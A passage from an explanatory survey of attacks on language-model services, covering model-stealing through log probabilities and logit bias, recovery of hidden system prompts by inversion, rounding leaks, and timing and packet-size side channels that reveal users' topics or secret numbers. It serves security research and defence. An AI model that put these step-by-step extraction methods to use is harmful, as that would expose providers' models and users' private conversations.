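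The members and non-members have no gap in dates, because the researchers took each data set from after the models' training cut-offs and used half the records as members and half as non-members. They created the members by fine-tuning the models on that half, with 100 passes through the records for three of the four open models and 200 for the other. The results show that a quiz can detect heavily repeated fine-tuning data, but they are little evidence about pre-training, in which a model may see a text once.

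The two-out-of-four rule also produces many false alarms. With four options per question, a model that guesses at random gets at least two right 26% of the time. Requiring all four to be correct would reduce this to 0.4%, but would also miss more members. Pre-training data would add another difficulty, because a model can learn a film's rating from any of a hundred pages, and a correct answer does not identify which one.

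### Weak detection and successful extraction

Membership tests barely beat guessing when averaged over typical texts, because most of those texts leave little trace in the model. Researchers have extracted nearly whole books from some of the same kinds of model, but those books are among the few texts that the model has memorised heavily.

Suppose a model has memorised 1% of its training texts so well that an attack always ranks them above non-members, and the other 99% leave no trace. The area under the curve is

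$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505$$

If a model had memorised 1% of a training set of a billion documents, that would be ten million documents, yet few of the tests above could distinguish the attack's results from guessing. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is a more sensitive measure. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack would catch about 2% of members, twice as many as guessing would. But in a sample of 1,000 members, that is only ten extra texts, and the test could miss a smaller memorised share.

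An attack can also identify a text as training data when extracting it is impractical. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 members that their attack had ranked highest, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Extraction requires the model to give the text a high probability, while membership inference requires only a difference between models that trained on the text and models that did not. If training raises the probability of a passage from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁸, the hundredfold increase may be strong evidence of membership, but nobody will ever sample that passage.

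A developer checking private records therefore needs both tests, because a patient's letter that no one could extract may still be detectable.

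## Log probabilities and the hidden parts of a language model

Log probabilities can reveal parts of the model as well as its training data. Tramèr and colleagues solved equations for every parameter of small classifiers, but this is infeasible for a network with billions of parameters and many non-linear steps. The last layer is easier to recover because it is linear and only softmax is applied to its output before the client receives the result.

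Two groups exploited this independently in early 2024. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models and measured the width of five. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used nearly the same method to estimate the width of another model, and proposed using it to detect when an owner changes a model.

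### A model with four tokens

A language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, s. The length of this list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Ws$$

The result, z, contains one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. Early Llama models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192.

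Suppose a model has only four tokens, A to D, and a hidden dimension of two. If the hidden state is (s₁, s₂), let the logits be s₁ for A, s₂ for B, s₁ + s₂ for C and 2s₁ − s₂ for D. Three prompts might give these outputs:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

The logits for prompt 3 equal those for prompt 2 minus those for prompt 1. Every further prompt also gives a combination of the rows for prompts 1 and 2, because two hidden numbers determine all four logits. The rank of the table is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built. It stays at two however many prompts the client sends, so the client learns the hidden dimension without seeing a hidden state.

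The client also learns the last layer in a scrambled form. The outputs for prompts 1 and 2 form the columns of a table with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This table equals WG, where W is the last layer and G is the two-by-two matrix whose columns are the two hidden states. More queries would not reveal G, because a model with last layer WG and each hidden state s replaced by G⁻¹s would produce the same logits. In a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, the last layer has about 410 million weights and G has about 17 million unknown numbers.

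Real logits contain rounding errors, so no output is an exact combination of the others. Both groups therefore used singular value decomposition, which breaks the table of outputs into independent patterns and measures the strength of each. Patterns that come from rounding are far weaker than the rest, so the strength drops sharply where they begin. The number of patterns before the drop is the hidden dimension. With Pythia 1.4B, the number of strong patterns grew with each new prompt until it reached 2,048, the true hidden dimension.

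Carlini and colleagues estimated the number of hidden dimensions in six open models and came within one of the true value for five. They estimated 757 for the smallest GPT-2, which has 768. At higher numerical precision all 768 were detectable, but about a dozen contributed almost nothing.

Log probabilities differ from the model's logits by an unknown constant for each prompt. Subtracting one reference token's log probability from all the others removes this constant. The resulting differences still depend linearly on the hidden state, so a matrix of them collected across prompts cannot have a rank greater than the hidden dimension.

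### Reaching tokens outside the top five

At the start of 2024, OpenAI returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias for up to 300 tokens at a time. The bias is a number from −100 to 100 that the server adds to a chosen token's logit. Customers use it to ban or encourage certain words, but an attacker can use it to push any token into the top five.

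Let R be the most likely token and i a token that the service would not normally report. The client adds a bias B to the logit of i. If N is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after this change, the service reports these log probabilities:

$$y_i = z_i + B - \log N, \qquad y_R = z_R - \log N$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown N and gives y_R − y_i = z_R − z_i − B, or

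$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

Suppose the four-token model returns only its top two log probabilities. For prompt 1, C is the most likely token and D the least likely. If we add a bias of 10 to D's logit, the service returns −7.00137 for C and −0.00137 for D. C's original logit therefore exceeds D's by −7.00137 + 0.00137 + 10 = 3, as in the table.

When a service returns five log probabilities, one has to be the reference, so each query reveals four logits. Measuring a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries per prompt. A client that wants only the hidden dimension can measure just slightly more tokens than the model has dimensions. Carlini and colleagues cut the number of queries further by using the biases to make the model repeat one token, so each reply contained log probabilities for several positions.

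The attack still works if the service returns only one log probability. Suppose the service reports only the top token's log probability and allows no bias except −1. If the client applies this bias to D in the example, D's probability falls and C's rises from 64.39% to 65.72%, because the probabilities must still add up to one. The client can calculate from that rise that D's original probability was 3.2%.

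The attack works even without log probabilities if the client can set the temperature to zero. The client searches for the smallest bias that makes the model output D, halving the range with each query, and finds that it is 3. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had already described this search. Carlini and colleagues made it faster by biasing many tokens at once, so that each reply shows which token had the highest score after the biases were added.

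The table gives the average precision of the recovered logits in bits. Each extra bit halves the error.

| What the client sees | Method | Precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five log probabilities | Comparison with a reference token | 23.0 bits | 0.25 |
| Top log probability | Bias of −1 | 6.1 bits | 1.0 |
| Chosen token only | Search for one token at a time | 7.2 bits | 10.0 |
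| Chosen token only | Search for many tokens at once | 18.0 bits | 3.7 |

A reply that names one of 300 tokens carries at most 8.2 bits of information. Carlini and colleagues used this kind of limit to estimate that their best method that doesn't use log probabilities needs less than twice the minimum possible number of queries.

### The width of OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five of its models and confirmed that the sizes they found for all five hidden dimensions were exactly right. The researchers published only three because OpenAI asked them to withhold the two for gpt-3.5-turbo.

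| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports extracting the last layer of only two models, ada and babbage. After correction for the unknown transformation G, the typical error in a weight was below 0.0007. For comparison, random weights were off by about 0.02 in tests on open models.

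Carlini and colleagues also used the outputs of ada and babbage to learn how these models rescale the hidden state before the last layer. LayerNorm, a common method, first subtracts the average of the hidden state's entries, which removes one dimension. The model then adds a fixed list of numbers that hides the missing dimension, but an attacker can cancel these numbers by subtracting the average output over all prompts. When the researchers did this, they found that both models were missing one dimension, which suggests that the models use LayerNorm.

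Finlayson and colleagues studied another version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and had no confirmation from OpenAI. Identical queries returned slightly different log probabilities, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. The researchers used the gap between the log probabilities of the two most likely tokens to identify which copy had answered, and they left those tokens unbiased to keep measuring it. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs for less than $1,000.

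The strength of the patterns dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Finlayson and colleagues nevertheless guessed that the hidden dimension was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the estimate. This guess is weak, because OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, which is not a power of two, and because the guess requires errors to have corrupted about 500 of the 6,000 outputs. They inferred from the same guess that the model uses about 7 billion parameters for each token, and noted that the total could be much higher if the model uses only some of its parameters at a time.

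A competitor cannot do much with a model's width or its last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of the attack and no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers. They were more concerned that an ordinary customer could recover exact parameters of a commercial language model at all.

### Noticing that a model has changed

In the four-token model, C's logit always equals A's plus B's, and D's always equals twice A's minus B's. A client who knows these rules can work out C and D from A and B for any new prompt. According to Finlayson and colleagues, this could cut the queries needed for a full output from about 20,000 to 800 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, once someone has collected the initial outputs.

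The rules also work as a signature of the last layer. Suppose the owner updates the four-token model and a familiar prompt now gives new logits of 2, 3, 5 and 1. These still satisfy both rules, so the last layer is probably the same, and the owner may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained another part of the model. If the logits were 2, 3, 6 and 1, the last layer must have changed.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on copies of a small Pythia model saved at different points in its training. An output from one copy fitted that copy's rules but not those of the copies saved just before and after it, or of any similar model they tried. An auditor could use this test to catch a company selling access to an open model in breach of its licence, although the company could evade the test by retraining the model slightly.

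They also suggested a way to recognize LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that changes a layer in only a few directions. LoRA would alter the rules in a similarly limited way, but they had no efficient algorithm for detecting this.

Carlini and colleagues treated their attack as a vulnerability and proposed defences. Finlayson and colleagues used nearly the same attack, but argued that services did not need to change their interfaces and that customers benefit when they can check which model they are paying for.

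### Recovering a hidden prompt

The hidden state summarizes the whole text so far, including any system prompt, and the next-token probabilities retain some of this information. Morris and colleagues replaced one word near the start of Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared the model's later predictions for the two versions. The probabilities of the most likely tokens soon became almost the same, but small differences remained among the unlikely ones.

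They trained a second model, an inverter, to turn those probabilities back into a prompt. They trained it on about 2.3 million prompts of up to 64 tokens, each paired with the target model's log probabilities for all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. On new prompts of the same general kind, the inverter recovered 27% of prompts exactly from Llama 2 7B and 23% from its chat version.

Many of the other reconstructions kept the form of the prompt but changed the details. The inverter reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize as one about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. Its results were also poor when the researchers removed even a modest part of the full list of probabilities.

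In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues used the low rank of the logits to shorten the list of log probabilities given to the inverter. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, about 4,600 log probabilities carry the same information as all 100,277, so they could give the inverter log probabilities from up to 64 successive steps of the reply instead of one. Later steps help because later words in a reply often depend on parts of the prompt that did not affect the first word. In one example, the inverter recovered the word "afraid" only when the model was about to write "fear".

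The table compares exact recovery rates for Llama 2 Chat, including a 2024 method that uses only the text of the replies.

| Prompts | One step of log probabilities | Text only | Up to 64 steps of log probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 23.4% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| Programming requests | 8.2% | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| Human-written chat prompts | 6.6% | 1.2% | 13.0% |

System prompts, the most obvious target, were much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues found that the tokens in the real and recovered prompts overlapped by 89% for general instructions, but by only 38% and 34% for two collections of system prompts. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised these figures to 51% and 44%. That may be enough to identify a system prompt's subject and some of its wording, but the recovered text is far from a copy. Nazir and colleagues think the likely reason for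 the difficulty is that developers train chat models not to reveal system prompts.

An attacker also needs an inverter trained on the target model. When Nazir and colleagues applied an inverter trained on Llama 2 7B Chat to the larger Llama 2 13B, the overlap on general instructions fell to 47%. On Mistral 7B it was 38%, compared with 61% for the text-only method.

Both groups worked with open models, whose log probabilities they could read directly. Training an inverter for a closed model would be very expensive. At 4,600 log probabilities per step and four per query, collecting one step for each of two million training prompts would take about 2.3 billion queries. After that, recovering a single prompt from 32 steps would take about 37,000 more queries.

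Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone and set the temperature to zero. This fails if the service also accepts a logit bias, since their own search recovers the probabilities under those conditions. Attackers can also recover a prompt from the text itself, as the table shows. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes another method that recovers prompts from text, for attackers who have the model's weights. Such attacks are realistic against companies such as DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights and also runs a public service.

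### Separating the bias from the log probabilities

The methods above all need a logit bias to recover log probabilities for tokens outside the few that the API reports. Both groups agreed that removing the logit bias would stop the extraction, but customers use it to control the output. Carlini and colleagues suggested letting customers submit a list of banned tokens instead, which would preserve some of that control.

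They also considered changing the model. An owner could add a non-linear step between two final layers so that the logits no longer have low rank, but the extra layer would be very large. Padding the last layer with false dimensions, filled with random numbers too small to affect the output, would take less computation. This made the smallest GPT-2 look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768, but it doesn't protect a hidden prompt.

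Adding noise to the logits makes the recovered weights less accurate, but also makes the model less useful. Carlini and colleagues tested noise that stayed the same when a client repeated a prompt. An attacker could still send more different prompts than the minimum, which might average out some of the noise. Many companies save memory by storing a model's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which also introduces small errors. In a test on Llama 7B, these errors made no meaningful difference to the attack.

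Limits on the number of biased queries per prompt are another possibility, though a customer can get around them by opening several accounts.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the log probabilities it returned. Customers noticed almost immediately. One, in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, dated the change to March 3, 2024, and found that a bias could still change which token the model chose. Another, in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, reported that the service now returned the top 20 log probabilities instead of five. Google also changed its interface to block the attack or make it more expensive, but Carlini and colleagues do not describe how.

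The separation makes the attack more expensive but does not prevent it, because the client can still search for the bias at which the model's choice changes. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting enough outputs to describe the last layer of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $512 with biased log probabilities and $16,384 with the simplest search. The faster search by Carlini and colleagues needs fewer than half as many queries as the simplest one. Someone who had collected the outputs could also publish them, which would let others calculate full outputs cheaply until the last layer changed.

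How well the search works today depends on the interface. OpenAI's current reference lists the bias as a whole number. If the server enforces this, a client can measure the gap between two logits only to the nearest unit. OpenAI also warns in *Create chat completion* that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. In January 2025, a customer reported in *API parameter logit_bias is non-functional, not affecting output at all* that even a bias of 100 had no effect on several GPT-4 models, but OpenAI's help page still describes the setting.

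Other services make different choices. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin describes getting an error when requesting log probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. Weights & Biases, which hosts language models, accepts a logit bias and a request for log probabilities in the same call.

| Interface | Log probabilities | Logit bias |
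|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before March 2024 | Top five, after the bias | −100 to 100, for up to 300 tokens |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | Optional; unaffected by the bias since March 2024, according to users | Whole numbers from −100 to 100, on supported models |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the OpenAI-style interface | Not supported, according to a reply on Google's forum | Not useful for this attack without log probabilities, except through a search |
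| Weights & Biases | Optional, with a chosen number of alternatives | Any number, including fractions |

The risk at a service like Weights & Biases depends on whether its log probabilities include the bias. If they do, the original attack would work there. It would reveal nothing new about the last layer of a model whose weights are already public, but it could help recover a hidden prompt.

### What rounding gives away

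All these methods leave the constant for each prompt unknown, because in exact arithmetic it affects neither the probabilities nor which token is chosen after a bias is added. But computers round their results, and Chen and Gong showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (October 2026) that this rounding can reveal the constant to a client who sees only the chosen token.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28 in one model, and 29.875 and 27.875 in another. The gap is 2 in both, so both models give probabilities of 88.1% and 11.9%. The client adds a bias of 2 to the more likely token's logit and 4 + 3 × 2⁻²¹ to the other's. In exact arithmetic, the less likely token would now have the higher logit in both models, by 3 × 2⁻²¹, or about 0.0000014.

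A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the spacing between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. The spacing is 2⁻¹⁹ just below 32 and 2⁻¹⁸ just above it. The server rounds each sum to the nearest available number:

| Original logits | Likelier token plus bias | Other token plus bias, exact | Other token plus bias, rounded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
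| 30 and 28 | 32 | 32 + 3 × 2⁻²¹ | 32 | Tie |
| 29.875 and 27.875 | 31.875 | 31.875 + 3 × 2⁻²¹ | 31.875 + 2⁻¹⁹ | Other token wins |

If the server's rule for ties favours the likelier token, the two models give different replies even though their probabilities are identical.

Chen and Gong turned this into a method for recovering the exact logits of two tokens, when both are positive, in at most 52 queries:

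1. Find the likeliest token with one query, then suppress it and find a second token with another.
2. Search for the gap between their logits by repeated halving, which takes up to 23 queries.
3. Use three queries near a power of two to find out which token wins ties.
4. Use up to three more to narrow down the likelier token's logit. Above the power of two, the rounding results repeat every four steps, and these queries show where in that cycle the logit falls.
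5. Search the remaining candidates by repeated halving, which takes up to 21 queries.

Negative logits take at most 49 queries. If the client already knows the differences between all the logits, one exact logit gives the rest.

Knowing the constant also makes it possible to recover a part of the last layer that the earlier methods miss. Adding the same list of numbers to every row of W changes all the logits for a prompt equally, so those methods cannot detect it. Chen and Gong recovered this missing part for a tiny model with 512 tokens and 64 hidden dimensions. Two of their three runs used 96 prompts and about 1.4 million token choices each. The copy was accurate to a few parts in a million, again up to an unknown transformation. Almost all of the queries were used to measure the differences between logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require far more queries.

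The guarantee of 52 queries depends on several assumptions. The logits must be identical across queries, and the server must always choose the highest-scoring token and break ties by a fixed rule. It must round each bias to 32 bits, then add it to the logit in a single rounded step. The client must also know a range that contains the more likely token's logit, and that range must be close enough to a power of two for the permitted biases to push the logit past that power.

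When Chen and Gong guessed this range from a few other prompts, they recovered both logits for 504 of 704 test prompts on 11 open models and got wrong answers for another 103. Searching several ranges and trying other tokens raised the total to 632 with no wrong answers, although these later tests used saved logits. The improved search also succeeded on all 128 prompts with each of three widely used serving programs, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, using an average of about 119 queries.

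Chen and Gong ran these programs themselves and did not test a commercial service. Their results suggest that a busy service would be harder to attack. Changing the number of prompts that the computer processed together shifted some logits by up to five rounding steps, and 15 of 16 recovered pairs differed between batches of one and batches of four. A commercial server's batches change constantly as other customers send requests. Repeating queries can correct occasional wrong replies about fixed logits, but it cannot identify an exact value if the logits keep changing. A service that accepts only whole-number biases would also block the tiny fractional biases in the example.

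The proposed fix is to subtract the largest logit from every logit before adding any bias. Both pairs in the example then become 0 and −2, so every later calculation is the same. In a test of 38,968 comparisons between sets of logits that differed only by a constant, the original method made a different choice in 2,578. Subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias removed all of these differences, but subtracting it afterwards removed none.

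The fix should make almost no difference to customers. Chen and Gong tested it with 9,216 random biases, and it never changed the choice of token. They also tried 3,168 biases that made two tokens almost equally likely, and the fix changed the choice in 369 cases, all of them ties created by rounding. A service that penalizes repeated words would need more care, because some penalties depend on the size of the logits, which the subtraction changes.

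The fix hides only the constant. A client who can set precise biases can still measure the differences between logits, which are enough to find the hidden dimension.

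## Response times that depend on content

A service that returns only text and accepts no logit bias still reveals how long the text took to produce. Several serving methods save money by doing less work on easy inputs, so an observer can infer from a fast response that the input was easy. That can be a clue to what the model trained on or to what a user is discussing.

### Networks that stop early

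A deep classifier can often pick the right label long before its last layer. A multi-exit network therefore has small extra classifiers at several depths. As soon as one is confident enough in a label, the network returns that label and skips the remaining layers. In *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured a multi-exit network that matched the original classifier's accuracy with half the arithmetic.

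Classifiers tend to be more confident about their training records, so these records leave at earlier exits and get faster answers. Li and colleagues worked out which exit each input took by sending a network many inputs and clustering the response times. A six-exit network produced six clusters a few milliseconds apart, one per exit. When each network had a graphics processor to itself and the researchers averaged ten timings per input, they identified the exit more than 99.9% of the time. When four networks shared each processor, average accuracy ranged from 71% to 99.7%, depending on the network and the data.

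Knowing which exit the model used for an input made membership inference more accurate. For one CIFAR-100 classifier, an attack that used confidence scores was right 68.0% of the time without this information and 76.8% with it. That test gave the attacker the exit directly, but exits inferred from timing worked almost as well.

Adding exits doesn't necessarily make a classifier leak more overall. An attack that ignored the exits was 87.4% accurate on an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier but averaged 59.1% on multi-exit versions of it. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the early exits, which use fewer layers and overfit less. The gap between training and test accuracy barely changed, but the gap between training and test loss shrank. This fits Jebreel and Sánchez's later finding that loss is a better indicator of leakage than accuracy.

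Li and colleagues timed networks on their own server and simulated the noise of a remote connection. If two exits are 5 milliseconds apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, telling them apart with 95% confidence takes about 770 timings of each record. The simulation assumed bell-shaped noise, but real network jitter is skewed, so the true number could be quite different.

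The simplest defence is to hold every answer until a full pass through the network would have finished, but this loses the time that early exits save. Li and colleagues propose adding a random delay just long enough to make neighbouring exits hard to tell apart. As in MemGuard, a hash of the input determines the random choice, so repeating a query produces the same delay. For tables of data, however, any change to a record gives a new hash, so an attacker could probably average out the delay by querying slightly altered records that leave at the same exit.

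### Attackers inside the data centre

An attacker with access to the machine may not need the model's response time. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *GATEBLEED*, studied recent Intel server processors that have a dedicated unit for multiplying matrices. To save power, the processor switches this unit off in stages when it is idle. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully on, and up to 20,000 cycles, or 10 microseconds, after a long idle period. An attacker whose program runs on the same processor core as the model can time their own multiplication. If it is fast, the model must have used the unit very recently.

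The researchers used this signal to infer membership for a 24-layer network that could stop after layer 12. They correctly identified 78% of members and wrongly flagged 16% of non-members, for an accuracy of 81%. If one candidate in ten were a member, about 35% of those flagged would be members. The paper also describes remote versions of the attack, but this result required running a program on the same core. An ordinary co-tenant of a language-model service does not have that access.

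Their results also show that equalizing a model's running time may not be enough. In one test on an image classifier, the early exit and the full path took essentially the same time, yet the attack identified the path 99.7% of the time. Keeping the matrix unit switched on removes the signal, but it increased power consumption by up to 12%. Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that mitigates the most serious variants.

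In the attacks above, the model's owner built the exits only to save computation. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a cloud provider that supplies a model with exits designed to leak information about its inputs. The customer runs the model in protected hardware, so the provider cannot see the inputs or answers but can still time each request. The provider chooses a sensitive property, such as a person's ethnicity, and trains the model to be unsure about inputs with that property until they reach a chosen exit, and confident about them there. It trains the model to be less confident about other inputs at that exit.

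Across ten properties, the attack averaged 79% precision and 71% recall, while accuracy on the main task fell by less than 1.3 percentage points. In one set of face photographs, 14.5% of which showed white men, the attack found 79% of the photographs of white men with 96% precision. It did worse on subtypes of breast tissue, with precision below 46%. Choosing exits partly at random or adding dummy computation reduced the leak, but both reduced the time saved by exiting early.

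### Draft, accept, reject

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, which is much faster than having it generate them one by one. The server keeps the drafted tokens before the first one the large model rejects, replaces that one with the large model's choice, and discards the rest before starting the next round.

Suppose the small model takes 5 milliseconds to draft each token and the large model takes 40 milliseconds to check all the drafted tokens together. A round with four drafted tokens takes 60 milliseconds, however many the large model accepts. The table shows one round for each of two tasks, treating every number as one token.

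| Task | Small model's draft | Result of the check | Tokens added | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count upwards from one | four, five, six, seven | All accepted | 4 | 15 ms |
| List random digits | nine, two, six, one | "nine" accepted, "two" replaced by "five" | 2 | 30 ms |

Predictable text arrives faster because the small model guesses more of it correctly. The customer learns little from the timing because they can already read the reply, but a network observer can use it to tell which parts of the reply were predictable.

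### Recognizing conversations by their rhythm

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) turned these timing differences into an attack. The observer sends known messages from their own account, typically 100 times or more each, and records the delays between packets in the replies. The observer then trains a classifier on these delays and applies it to the victim's traffic.

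The researchers first tested five ways of speeding up open models. They could tell almost perfectly whether a user had asked for the first 50 numbers in order or for 50 random numbers. They limited each reply to 150 tokens so that its length would not reveal which request the user had made. They then simulated longer conversations about either medical symptoms or programming. After ten messages, they identified the topic between 89.5% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the speed-up method, compared with 50% for guessing. An observer on a real network would face many more than two topics, and the one of interest might be rare.

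OpenAI had not said how it served its models, so Carlini and Nasr compared response times for easy prompts, such as counting to 100, and hard ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The GPT-4 version of June 2023 was equally fast on both. Preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo were about 10% faster on the easy prompts, and the version released in April 2024 was twice as fast on easy prompts as on hard ones. Attacks also became more successful with each version the pair tested.

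GPT-3.5 was the least vulnerable of these models, but the delays between its tokens were enough to distinguish ordered from random numbers with 94.7% accuracy. From around the 50th token, ordered numbers arrived as a pause followed by two very quick tokens, while random numbers kept their earlier timing.

The same test on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was initially only 60% accurate. Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, so the two sequences of delays no longer lined up. But each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the researchers could count the tokens in a packet from its size. Accuracy rose to 100% after they used these counts to align the delays token by token.

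Carlini and Nasr also tested the ChatGPT website, again using sizes and timing. From a single reply, they identified whether the question was medical or about programming with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. They used only 40 questions and sent each 20 times, so their classifier may have learned to recognize particular questions as well as topics. When ChatGPT wrote stories in ten languages, they identified the language 49% of the time for GPT-4 and 48% for GPT-4o, compared with 10% for guessing.

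An attacker would have to keep collecting new examples, because the patterns did not always last. Over a month, the attack on Claude stayed accurate, while the attack on GPT-4 slowly got worse. The attack on GPT-3.5 stayed accurate for most of the month and then suddenly became no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

### Making the draft fail on purpose

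An observer can learn much more if they control part of the prompt. Carlini and Nasr imagine a company whose research tool sends a user's private text to another company's language model. The tool's owner writes the instructions that go with the text and can time the replies, but cannot read the text or the replies.

In the first experiment, the private text was one of 1,000 known questions. The attacker had the model answer it repeatedly with 100 different instructions, such as explaining the answer to a five-year-old or talking like a pirate. Each instruction produced a different timing pattern, and by combining the patterns the attacker identified the question every time.

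The second experiment didn't require a list of possible texts. The prompt contained a secret number between 1 and 1,000, and the attacker added a yes-or-no question about its first digit. The attacker looked for wording that the large model understood but the small one did not. With the best wording, the small model always drafted "no". If the right answer was "no", the large model usually accepted the draft, and the second token followed quickly. If the right answer was "yes", the large model rejected the first token, and the second token came later because it needed a new draft.

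Asking whether the first digit was X worked only 56.2% of the time, because the two models usually gave the same answer. The researchers had GPT-4o rephrase the question, kept the versions that worked best and repeated the process for ten rounds. The rephrasing cost about 20 cents, and afterwards the timing gave the right answer 97.2% of the time when the large model had 7 billion parameters and 99.3% when it had 70 billion.

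Carlini and Nasr's abstract mentions phone and credit card numbers, but an error is more likely with longer numbers. Testing ten possible values for each digit of a 16-digit card number takes 160 questions. If each answer independently had a 97.2% chance of being right, all 160 would be right only about 1% of the time. The researchers suggest using the questions to narrow the possibilities to a few thousand, then identifying the right number with the method from the first experiment.

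### Counting the accepted tokens

Network delays make timing unreliable. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) uses packet sizes instead. If a server sends all the tokens from one round together, a larger packet usually means that more of the draft was right.

Researchers ran an open model with speculative decoding on a server more than 1,500 miles from the user, who asked one of 50 medical questions. The attacker had already recorded 30 replies to each question. The table shows how often the attacker identified the question the user asked, compared with 2% for random guessing.

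| Temperature | Packet sizes | Arrival times | Arrival times, simulated heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77.6% | 14.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.6 | 65.6% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.8 | 44.8% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| 1.0 | 24.0% | 4.8% | 2.8% |

Both attacks did worse at higher temperatures because the wording of the replies varied more. The results for arrival times are consistent with Carlini and Nasr's, since choosing among 50 similar questions is much harder than choosing between two messages or topics. Wei and colleagues assumed that heavy load would not affect their own method, but unusual delays could disrupt it too because it adds up the sizes of packets that arrive within 55 milliseconds of each other.

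The attacker in the table knew the exact wording of all 50 questions. In separate tests of three other kinds of speculative decoding, rephrasing the questions reduced the best accuracy to between 19% and 40%. When the attacker instead prepared with their own list of common diseases, they named a disease with similar symptoms 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing.

Speculative decoding can also expose data to an ordinary client. One method drafts text by looking up what came next in a store of earlier documents. When several tokens arrive together, the client knows the sequence is in the store. Wei and colleagues recovered about 200,000 different sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 chatbot conversations. A company can avoid this leak by filling the store only with public text.

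### The length of the reply

The total response time can leak information even if the service sends the whole reply at once, because longer replies generally take longer. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) showed that the number of tokens in a reply can reveal the language of a translation or the result of a classification.

Tokenizers split some languages into smaller pieces than others, so the same content takes more tokens in those languages. An observer who sees the size of an encrypted translation and the time it took can estimate the number of bytes per token, and can also compare the translation's size with the original's. Using these two ratios over 50 requests from one user, Zhang and colleagues identified the target language 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. They always recognized Chinese and Russian, but recognized Spanish only 52% of the time on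 one model. With exact token counts, a single request to that model gave 48% accuracy across ten languages, compared with 83% for 50 requests.

In the classification tests, the researchers asked models to choose one of two labels and explain the choice. Some models wrote longer explanations for one label than for the other. The researchers could identify GPT-4o's choice 86.9% of the time from exact token counts and 74.7% of the time from response times measured over the internet. These tests used tasks and sample answers that increased the difference in length. On another model, average accuracy fell to between 63% and 67% when the sample answers were equal in length.

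Response time correlated much more strongly with token count for models on the researchers' own computer (at least 0.987) than for GPT-4o on OpenAI's service (0.370). GPT-4o's speed could more than double or halve with the load, so the attacker sent their own requests every minute to measure the current speed and correct for it. This correction raised accuracy by six percentage points on the worst of five days.

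A client can use total response time to study the model itself. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes timing requests of different lengths and comparing the results with those of open models to estimate how many layers and parameters the hidden model has.

### What is known about current services

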